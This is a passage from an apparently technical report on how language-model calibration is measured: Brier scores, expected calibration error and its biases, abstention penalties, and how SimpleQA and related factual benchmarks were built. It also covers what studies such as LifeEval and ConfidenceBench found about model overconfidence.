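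The split explains why always saying 65% scores better. That strategy has no reliability penalty and no resolution, so its score is just the uncertainty term, 0.2275. The original model's slight ability to separate good answers from bad improves its score by 0.0025, but its overstated confidence worsens it by 0.02. Correcting 90% to 70% removes the whole penalty and keeps the improvement. The reliability term is therefore the improvement available from relabelling the confidence figures, here 0.245 − 0.225 = 0.02. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) base a method of estimating calibration error on this fact in *V-ECE*.

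The uncertainty term makes Brier scores harder to compare between language models than between weather forecasters. Forecasters in the same city predict the same weather, so the term is the same for all of them. A language model predicts whether its own answers are right, so the term changes with its accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475, while one that is right 65% of the time and always gives 65% confidence has a score of 0.2275. The two models are equally well calibrated and have the same discrimination, so a lower Brier score can come from higher accuracy alone.

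*Confidence Bench* uses multiple-choice questions with four options, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare each model with a guesser who picks at random and states 25% confidence. The guesser's expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence gets a worse score, 0.25, although it is twice as accurate and just as well calibrated. The same happens to any model that always states its own accuracy, if that accuracy is between 25% and 75%. A score above 0.1875 therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is badly calibrated.

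### Where expected calibration error goes wrong

ECE is easy to read, since 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points between confidence and accuracy. But the figure depends on how the experimenter draws the bins. Suppose a model gets 35 of 50 answers right at 90% confidence and 40 of 50 right at 60%. With bins ten points wide, both gaps are 0.20 and so is the ECE. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero.

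Narrow bins have a different problem. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, point out that a tiny change in confidence can change ECE drastically. Suppose a model assigns 50% confidence to each of 100 answers and half are right, so its ECE is zero. If its confidence rose to 50.1% on the right answers and fell to 49.9% on the wrong ones, a bin boundary at 50% would separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and the ECE would jump to about 0.50.

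Small samples also push ECE upwards. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 50% confidence to 20 answers that fall in one bin. Exactly ten will be right in only about 18% of such tests, and the bin will show an average gap of about 0.09 even though the true gap is zero. These chance gaps don't cancel between bins, because ECE averages their sizes and ignores their signs. At a true accuracy of 90%, the average chance gap is smaller, about 0.05. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so at 50% accuracy a bin needs about 1,600 answers to bring the average down to 0.01.

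Tests small enough for this to matter are common. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compute ECE with ten bins on 200 questions, which would put 20 in each bin if they were spread evenly. But they use the Brier score as their main measure and warn that ECE is sensitive to the number of bins. When Wei and colleagues plotted sampled agreement, they sorted their 4,326 SimpleQA questions into 30 bins of about 144 each, enough to keep the average chance gap to about 0.03 or less.

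Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulations to measure the bias in expected calibration error (ECE). They generated confidence figures resembling those of real image classifiers and set the true accuracy at each confidence level, so they knew the true calibration error. In one simulation they drew 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated model, sorted them into 15 bins of equal width, and repeated this a million times. ECE was systematically large, even though the true error was zero. Averaged over many tests, the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which means that ECE understates the difference between well-calibrated and poorly calibrated models. With unlimited data, ECE is instead too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. The best number of bins therefore grows with the size of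 the test.

The bias also led to wrong decisions when Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three methods of correcting the confidence of each of ten image classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers. With their own version of ECE, it matched for seven. Their version puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. This is harder to do with stated confidence, because if a model writes "95" on a third of its answers, there is no principled way to divide those answers among bins. Giving each stated number its own bin is simpler.

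ECE is also not proper. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, where the probabilities are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. If the forecaster reports them honestly and the reports aren't binned, each event forms its own group, and its outcome of 0 or 1 is at least a third away from the report. Honest reporting therefore gives an ECE of at least 0.33, while reporting 50% every time gives one close to zero. Binning reduces the penalty for honesty but doesn't remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all of one's forecasts with their average never increases ECE or its binned versions, whatever the outcomes. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can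 bring ECE to exactly zero by deliberately misreporting, which honest reporting generally can't do. A developer who tuned a model to minimise ECE could end up with one that always reports the same confidence.

### Smoothing and other remedies

Smoothed ECE replaces the bins with a sliding average. At each level of confidence, Błasiok and Nakkiran average the differences between outcome and confidence over all the answers, using a bell curve to give the most weight to answers whose confidence is close to that level. Answers at 59% and 61% are therefore treated as close together, even where a bin boundary at 60% would have separated them. The score is the average size of these smoothed differences, with more weight on levels where the model gives more answers.

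The width of the bell curve now affects the score as the bin width did, and a poor choice would bring back the old problem. Widening the curve never raises the score, so the method uses the width that equals the score it produces. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a computer can find this width quickly by repeatedly halving the search range. The result approximates how far the confidence figures would have to move for the model to be perfectly calibrated, so the model that shifted from 50% to 50.1% and 49.9% would get a score near zero. On one set of predictions that Błasiok and Nakkiran plot, ordinary ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and the smoothed version is 0.138, give or take 0.016.

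Some researchers set the smoothing width themselves instead of using the automatic choice. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes it at 0.05 to make its results easier to compare with older work that used bins of that size, although this slightly weakens the mathematical guarantees. Smoothing removes the jumps at bin boundaries but not sampling error, so a small test still needs a margin of error.

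ECE tends to overestimate calibration error in small tests. Berta and colleagues instead train a correction on part of the data and measure how much it improves the confidence figures on the rest. A poor correction misses some of the error, so their estimate is on average at or below the true value. They also prove that no estimator can be entirely unbiased. Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that honest reporting minimises. It splits the answers into two bins at a random confidence level, adds up the differences between confidence and outcome in each bin, squares the two totals, and averages over all possible splits. Chance adds the same expected amount whatever the model reports, so misreporting brings no advantage.

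### Scoring a model that may decline to answer

None of these scores deals with a model that says "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and abstaining scores 0. A model whose answer has probability q of being right expects q − k(1 − q) points from answering. That is more than zero only when

q > k / (1 + k).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores 0. With k = 1, answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50%, and with k = 9, when its confidence is above 90%. With k = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

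*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the threshold instead. It proposes that a test should tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and that a mistake should lose t/(1 − t) points. This is the same rule, because solving t = k/(1 + k) for k gives k = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. For 75% the formula gives 3, but the paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

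The prompt needs to state the confidence threshold for answering because the best behaviour depends on it. Without it, a model that answers less often scores higher than one that answers more often when the penalty for errors is heavy, but lower when the penalty is light, so neither is better in general. When the prompt states the threshold, one model can be best at every setting by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and an experimenter can test it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

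In the running example, a model told to answer only when it is more than 80% confident would give the 50 answers in which it has 90% confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer at that threshold is 4 points, so with 35 right and 15 wrong it would score 35 − 4 × 15 = −25. It would have scored higher by abstaining, but its overconfidence led it to answer.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as being right on at least a share t of the answers given, which is a weaker condition than the scoring rule sets. Suppose t is 80%, and a model gives 50 answers with a 99% chance of being right and 50 with a 61% chance. It would meet the target by being right on 80% overall, but under the scoring rule it should withhold the second 50.

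Abstention scoring also has a close connection with the Brier score. He and colleagues note that multiplying all the points by 1 − t leaves the threshold where it was. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. Now suppose that every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that the model answers whenever its confidence p is above the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns p − p²/2 and a wrong one loses p²/2. Both equal

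½ [y − (p − y)²],

which is half of a point for being right minus the Brier penalty. This is the same combination that gives an honest model an expected total of q². It suits someone who doesn't yet know how costly mistakes will be, while a single penalty suits someone who does.

### The loophole in SimpleQA's F-score

Wei and colleagues sort each SimpleQA response into right, wrong or not attempted, and combine the counts in an F-score. This is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers out of all questions, and right answers out of questions attempted. With c right, i wrong and n not attempted,

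F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

The researchers acknowledge that the score rewards guessing. Answering one more question adds 2 to the denominator and skipping it adds 1, so a wrong guess lowers the score only slightly more than skipping does. They prove that a guess with a 50% chance of being right always raises the expected score.

The loophole is wider than that. If the chance of being right is q, the same algebra shows that guessing raises the expected score whenever q is above c/(2c + 2i + n + 1), which on a large test is almost exactly half the F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore raises its expected score by guessing whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. SimpleQA's score is modelled on the F1 score for classifiers, for which Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved the equivalent rule in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014). *An interpretable alternative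 to the F1 measure* (2023) gives a short derivation.

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, gets 300 right and 200 wrong, and skips 500. Its F-score is 600/1,500, or 40%. If it guesses on the 500 it skipped, with a 25% chance of being right each time, it ends with about 425 right and 575 wrong. Its F-score rises to 42.5%, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, its total would fall from 100 to −150.

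Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty as an alternative, and this can change how real models rank. The next table applies two such penalties to their 2024 results for four models and gives the scores in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Points, k = 1 | Points, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | −5.4 | −390 |
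| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | −14.5 | −171 |

GPT-4o comes second by F-score and last under either penalty. Claude 3 Haiku, which was right on one question in twenty, comes first of the four when each wrong answer loses 9 points, because it attempted so few questions. A program that always said "I don't know" would score zero and beat them all. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody had told the models about a penalty, so they could not adjust to it. Still, it shows that a penalised score should be reported with the share of questions attempted, because otherwise a useless model can look safe.

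### Which scores to report together

The right combination of measures depends on how the user will use the confidence figures. Someone who reads "90%" and acts on it needs the calibration curve, with the number of answers behind each point, and signed overconfidence, which shows whether the figures are too high or too low. Someone who can check only some of the answers needs AUROC or the curve described by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, which plots accuracy as the model withholds its least confident answers. In the example, withholding the answers given with 60% confidence raises accuracy only from 65% to 70%.

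*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both ECE and AUROC, which is a sensible minimum, though ECE is the weaker of the two. A better set for comparing models is accuracy, signed overconfidence, AUROC and the Brier score split into its three parts. Accuracy shows how much of a low Brier score comes from answering more questions correctly, and the split shows whether the rest comes from stated confidence that matches accuracy or from separating good answers from bad. ECE is still worth including for comparison with earlier work, provided the experimenter also reports the bins, the number of answers and a margin of error. For a model that may abstain, the essential figures are its score under a stated penalty for wrong answers and the share of questions it attempted.

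Even a full set of averages can hide the error that matters most to a particular user. In the example, the ECE of 0.10 suggests that the stated confidence levels are off by about ten percentage points on average. But a company that accepts answers without checking whenever confidence is above 85% would accept only the answers given at 90%, and those are off by 20 points.

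## How are factual questions made checkable?

Calibration scores need answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong. People would disagree about how to mark answers to many everyday questions, so the makers of factual tests write questions whose answers are easy to mark. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, is a well-documented case. Its original ranking of models is out of date. The best model in those results, o1-preview, got 42.7% of the questions right, and by December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 72.1% on a corrected version, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The way SimpleQA was built still matters because later tests follow many of the same rules, and those rules affect what the calibration results mean.

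### Writing questions with one answer

Wei and colleagues had AI trainers, people paid to write and check material for AI developers, browse the web and write short questions with answers. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" breaks this rule because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right. To specify which true answer counts, trainers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

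The answer also had to stay the same over time. Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* could change with each new season, so a question about her partner had to name a season. Writers could not add "as of 2023", because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the questions contrived. Every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that all models trained on data up to that date could have learned the answer.

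The trainer who wrote each question linked to a page that supported the answer. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and judged whether it had a single indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same over time. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed, if the second trainer doubted either point, or if all the sources came from one website.

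About a third of the answers in the finished set are dates, and a quarter are people's names. Wikipedia is a source for roughly 3,500 of the questions, so the test mostly covers encyclopedic detail.

### How many of the answers in the key are wrong

As a final check, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 randomly chosen questions to a third trainer. The automatic grader judged that 94.4% of this trainer's answers matched the key. The researchers read the other 56 themselves and found these causes:

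| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The question or the key was faulty | 28 |
| The grader rejected a right answer | 15 |
| The third trainer gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |

"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" estimates an error rate of about 3% for its SimpleQA benchmark, based on 28 faulty questions. Some were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. A few had two right answers, such as one about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition, since it was there in both 2014 and 2015.

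The estimate assumes that the grader never accepted a wrong answer from the third trainer. It also can't include mistakes that all three trainers shared, perhaps because they had read the same web page.

A 3% error rate in the test matters most at high confidence. A model that knew every answer and always stated 99% confidence would be marked right about 97% of the time, so it would look overconfident by two points. That is much smaller than the gaps of 20 to 61 points between stated confidence and accuracy that Wang and colleagues found on SimpleQA in 2026, but it means the test cannot show whether answers given at 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

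### Three grades and an automatic grader

A ChatGPT model reads the question, the reference answer and the response, then gives the response one of three grades. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the men's 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Rule | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the key's answer and does not contradict it | Weghorst, with the minutes of his goals |
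| Incorrect | Contradicts the key in any way, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Does not fully give the key's answer, and does not contradict it | Advice to look it up online |

Wei and colleagues read 100 responses of each grade and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300, though they acknowledge that this was not a formal study. In the quality check, the grader rejected 15 of the third trainer's right answers, or about 1.6%. Both figures suggest that the grader adds less error than the answer key does on short answers like these.

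The grades do not depend on how much doubt a response expresses. Under the grader's instructions, a response that names Barack Obama's daughters correctly but then expresses doubt still counts as correct, while a wrong name introduced with "it's possible" counts as incorrect. An experimenter who wants to measure calibration therefore has to collect the model's confidence separately.

The third grade records whether the model declined to answer, which can distinguish models that get similar shares of the questions right. GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% right and o1-mini 8.1%. But o1-mini declined to answer 28.5% of the questions, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini, and so gave far fewer wrong answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that reasoning models may use their extra thinking to recognise when they can't answer correctly. The F-score that combines the three grades gives little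 credit for declining to answer, because of the loophole described above.

### The two calibration tests

Wei and colleagues measured confidence both by asking models to state it as a percentage and by sampling repeated answers to see how often they agreed. When they sorted the stated percentages into 15 bins of equal width, accuracy rose with stated confidence. The larger model was better calibrated in both pairs they compared, o1-preview over o1-mini and GPT-4o over GPT-4o-mini. But every model's accuracy was consistently well below its stated confidence.

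When confidence was measured by how often a model gave the same answer in 100 attempts at each question, accuracy again rose with confidence in every model, and the larger models were again better calibrated. The o1-preview model overstated its confidence when asked for a percentage, but the frequency of its answers roughly matched their accuracy.

That good result for o1-preview depends partly on how the researchers counted matching answers. Matching them by exact text can only lower the share of the most common answer, which makes a model look less confident. When Wang and colleagues grouped answers by meaning instead, all five of their models had large calibration errors. They tested different models, so their results don't show how o1-preview would have scored, but it could have been overconfident on this measure too.

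### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a revised, 1,000-question version of SimpleQA from a group at Google. The group found wrong answers in the original key, too many questions on some topics, and a lot of repetition. For example, 119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Repetition makes a calibration curve look more certain than it is, because a model that is bad at Colombian founding dates will make much the same mistake on all 119 questions.

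The table shows how they reduced the set, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after each step.

| Step | Questions left | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
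| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of values for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Models score about the same on average on the old and new versions of the test, but only because two changes cancel out. Correcting the answer key and the marking made the test easier, and removing easy questions made it harder.

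Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because of conflicting sources or ambiguity. This is about four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. Stricter checking may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that, in earlier filtering steps, Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Such questions are more likely to have a wrong answer key, because a wrong key causes correct answers to be marked wrong.

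Numerical answers needed a different fix, because the original grader required them to match the key to the last significant figure. For example, it rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the key was 2,111,578, a difference of 46. The revised key gives an acceptable range for each number. Small counts must usually be exact, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and those above 10,000 by about 5%. This change alone raised Gemini's score by almost two points. Measured overconfidence would fall by a similar amount, so even on factual questions the measurement depends a little on what the test makers judge to be close enough.

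Haas and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the grader by having it mark each response ten times with a lot of randomness, then reading the responses whose grades varied most. One source of trouble was responses that listed several possible answers without choosing one. These could count as incorrect under the original instructions, but they count as not attempted under the new ones.

Corrections like these don't always reach other tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in older tests, such as the mathematics set GSM8K, reappear in newer tests built from them because the later developers assume the original answer key is correct.

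SimpleQA Verified measures only what a model can recall. Models that can use tools such as web search score almost perfectly on it. Scores also depend on how willing a model is to guess. In the results from Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 was right on 54% of the questions it attempted and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 56%, but Claude attempted only 36% of the questions and Gemini 99%. According to Epoch AI's page *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group changed its own runs of the test in August 2026 to deal with this. It now tells models that wrong answers carry no penalty and asks for a single best guess. Among the models Epoch retested, the average share of questions they declined to answer fell from 15% to under 1%.

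The new prompt is useful for studying calibration because almost every question gets an answer that can be given a confidence figure. Without it, a model that declines the questions it is least confident about would be tested only on the rest. The drawback is that the results include guesses the model would not normally give.

Some developers now use other tests of recall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses *AA-Omniscience*, a test from Artificial Analysis. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 leads on this test with 79% accuracy.

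### The effect of keeping only hard questions

After writing a question for SimpleQA, the trainer also looked at responses to it from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. This rule keeps the test hard enough to separate good models, but it also makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions.

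Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of its answers on 1,000 questions. It always gets 600 of them right, and it gets the other 400 right half the time. That makes about 800 right answers, so the model is perfectly calibrated. A test maker then has the model answer each question four times and keeps only the questions it gets wrong at least once. This removes all 600 of the reliable questions and leaves about 375 of the others. When the model answers these again, it still states 80% confidence but is right only 50% of the time. The test therefore shows 30 points of overconfidence, even though the model was calibrated on the full set.

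The same effect applies to other models if they find the same questions hard. Wei and colleagues checked whether their test was hard only for OpenAI's models, and found that Anthropic's Claude models did poorly too. This supports the test's difficulty, but it also suggests that the bias extends beyond the models used to choose the questions. The size of the bias may differ between models, so it is risky to compare two models' overconfidence on SimpleQA alone. SimpleQA Verified went through a second round of this selection, with newer models from three companies.

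In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how confident they were in their answers to six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, but all except the smallest model were underconfident on easy science questions and reading passages. Michael and colleagues say regression to the mean is the simplest explanation of this pattern in people, and they expected the same of models. Confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy, so when questions get harder, accuracy falls further than confidence does.

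Selecting questions that models get wrong can't fully explain their overconfidence, though. In one test by Michael and colleagues, models were given a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated the probability that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Nobody had selected these questions for being ones that models fail, and the wording made the difficulty plain, but the models didn't lower their confidence enough. The test did not use SimpleQA, so it is unknown how much of the overconfidence on SimpleQA comes from the choice of questions. The finding that accuracy rises with confidence is more reliable, since choosing hard questions would not by itself produce that pattern.

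Later tests have also selected for difficult questions. The recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts from questions that reflect the interests of many users, but keeps only those that are challenging for models. *GRACE* (2025) has writers produce questions that are hard for models but that people can still answer, which should make errors less likely to come from a badly written question. To estimate how overconfident a model is in normal use, a researcher would need a random sample of the questions that users ask, including the easy ones.

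### What the rules exclude

Even a random sample of questions would have to leave out many that have no answer key. SimpleQA asks for the date on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold in the United States. It could not ask how many copies the album has sold so far, because the answer changes, or whether it is a country album, because critics might disagree. "How was the album made and received?" would need an answer with many parts, and "Is it worth hearing?" calls for an opinion. SimpleQA's rule about sources also excludes facts that appear on only one website.

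Wei and colleagues call SimpleQA's narrow scope its main limitation. They say it is an open question whether a model that gives accurate short answers will also be accurate in long responses containing many facts.

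## Does confidence track accuracy on checkable questions?

Most studies find that a language model is right more often when it is more confident. How closely its confidence matches the share of questions it gets right depends on how hard the questions are, how researchers obtain the confidence figures and which model they test.

### Base models and lettered options

The first broad evidence came from Kadavath and colleagues, who tested four base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. Much of their evidence came from multiple-choice questions, where they measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to each option letter. The questions came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and several other tests, including MMLU's exam questions and LogiQA's logic problems. The largest model was well calibrated even on LogiQA, which language models of the time found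 difficult. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included a few solved examples. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across the BIG-Bench tasks, so the good results did not come only from tasks that the models found easy.

The results depended on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration got much worse, because even the largest model was strongly biased against that option. With an ordinary list, a model only has to compare the options, while "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each one is true. The researchers then showed the models one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated in this format too, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

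Kadavath and colleagues also gave the models a harder test, judging their own answers. The tasks were trivia questions, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, programming and filling in the missing last word of a passage. The models were asked for P(True), the probability that a given answer was correct. With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration and, to a lesser extent, discrimination.

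Answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be correct were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Listing the model's other answers in the prompt improved its ratings more for short answers than for programs and written-out solutions. The smallest models' answers were the easiest for models of every size to judge. A larger model's own work is therefore harder for it to check, because its mistakes are more plausible.

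### Stated confidence in post-trained models

Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 11 post-trained models from 2024 and 2025, and registered their analysis plan in advance. The models were overconfident by nine points on average, but the gap between confidence and accuracy varied widely between sets of questions. The next table shows averages across the 11 models.

| Question set | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
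|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| Ready-made answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| Guesses at a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| Science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| Reading passages from a college admission test | 82% | 94% | −12 |

For the ready-made answers, the prompt told the model that it had written the answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, although only 52% of the answers were right. The average confidence of OpenAI's o3 was 54%.

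The average for the logic puzzles combines two different groups of models. Four models got 95% to 97% of the puzzles right. Three of these were within five points of perfect calibration on average, and the fourth, o3, was underconfident by 15 points. The other seven got only 29% to 45% right, yet their average confidence ranged from 64% to 90%. One model can therefore look badly overconfident on the same questions where another looks well calibrated or underconfident. These results cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept just those for which every model gave a usable response.

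### Why noise makes hard questions look worse

Psychologists call this mix of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. It can appear even in a perfectly calibrated model if its estimates of difficulty are noisy.

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy questions, which it gets right 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 50% of the time. It misjudges the difficulty of a quarter of each kind. Three quarters of the questions that seem easy to it are easy, so it gets 80% of them right. It gets 60% of the questions that seem hard right. If it states 80% confidence for the first group and 60% for the second, it is perfectly calibrated.

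An experimenter who sorts the same answers by true difficulty gets a different picture:

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | ¾ × 80% + ¼ × 60% = 75% | 90% | −15 |
| Hard | ¼ × 80% + ¾ × 60% = 65% | 50% | +15 |
| All | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The model's only error here is that its confidence doesn't reflect how hard some questions are, so the hard-easy effect alone is not evidence that a model overstates its confidence.

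Noise of this kind moves overconfidence from one group of questions to another without changing the overall average, so it cannot fully explain a nine-point gap across all questions. Either the test contains more hard questions than the model's confidence reflects, or the model tends to be overconfident. Michael and colleagues think the difficulty of their questions explains part of the gap. They also point out that a model can lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing.

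### LifeEval

A logic puzzle and a science question differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question asks a model to guess a person's age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Guessing to within 20 years is easy for a man who has already reached 80, while guessing to within one year is very hard for someone young.

The scoring uses life tables from the US Social Security Administration, which give the chance that a person of a given sex and age dies within the year. If the model guesses age k with a margin of r years, the true probability that it is right is

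P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Because the test compares stated confidence directly with this probability, the score doesn't depend on when any particular person happened to die. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average.

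With the one-year margin, average confidence was more than three times the true probability. With the 20-year margin, the models were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. Reasoning models did much better than the others, which Michael and colleagues call chat models.

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
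| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence for each 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The last row measures the hard-easy effect, where difficulty is the chance that even the best guess would be wrong. A model that made good guesses but always stated the same confidence would score 10. Claude Haiku 3 scored almost exactly 10. Its stated confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with the size of the margin. Noise in judging difficulty is a weak explanation for this, since the prompt states the margin.

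Some models may have learned the life tables in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 22% of all responses and about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one of 751 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model, which had a calibration error of just 0.040. Memorised tables therefore can't explain the whole advantage of the reasoning models. Reasoning may not explain all of it either, because the chat models they were compared with included older and smaller ones.

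### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. They divided the questions equally among four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom.
- Calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
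- Exact recall of text, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- Facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. Low accuracy can explain some of those scores, but not the worst one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367. A model that always states its own accuracy as its confidence never scores above 0.25, so at least 0.117 of Flash-Lite's score must come from miscalibration.

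One volunteer answered all the questions with internet access and a minute for each, and scored 0.105, about the same as the two best models. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and the volunteer got only 70.5% of the questions right. Stating 70.5% confidence on every question would have scored 0.208, so varying their confidence improved the volunteer's score by 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. Stating that figure on every question would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by only 0.040. By this measure, the volunteer was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, possibly because they knew which answers they had managed to look up. One volunteer is a weak basis for comparing the models with people in general.

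Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On the questions meant to be unknowable, the better models often gave 25% confidence, the figure for a pure guess, but were right far more often than that, so some of these questions may have been easier to guess than their author intended.

Some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models refused to quote copyrighted books, and the researchers counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. This moves a model's score towards 0.1875 regardless of how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Each category also has only 50 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

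### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest gaps between confidence and accuracy come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, models answer each question and give a confidence figure, and o3-mini checks the answers against a key. The page reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap across groups of answers. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in ordinary ECE.

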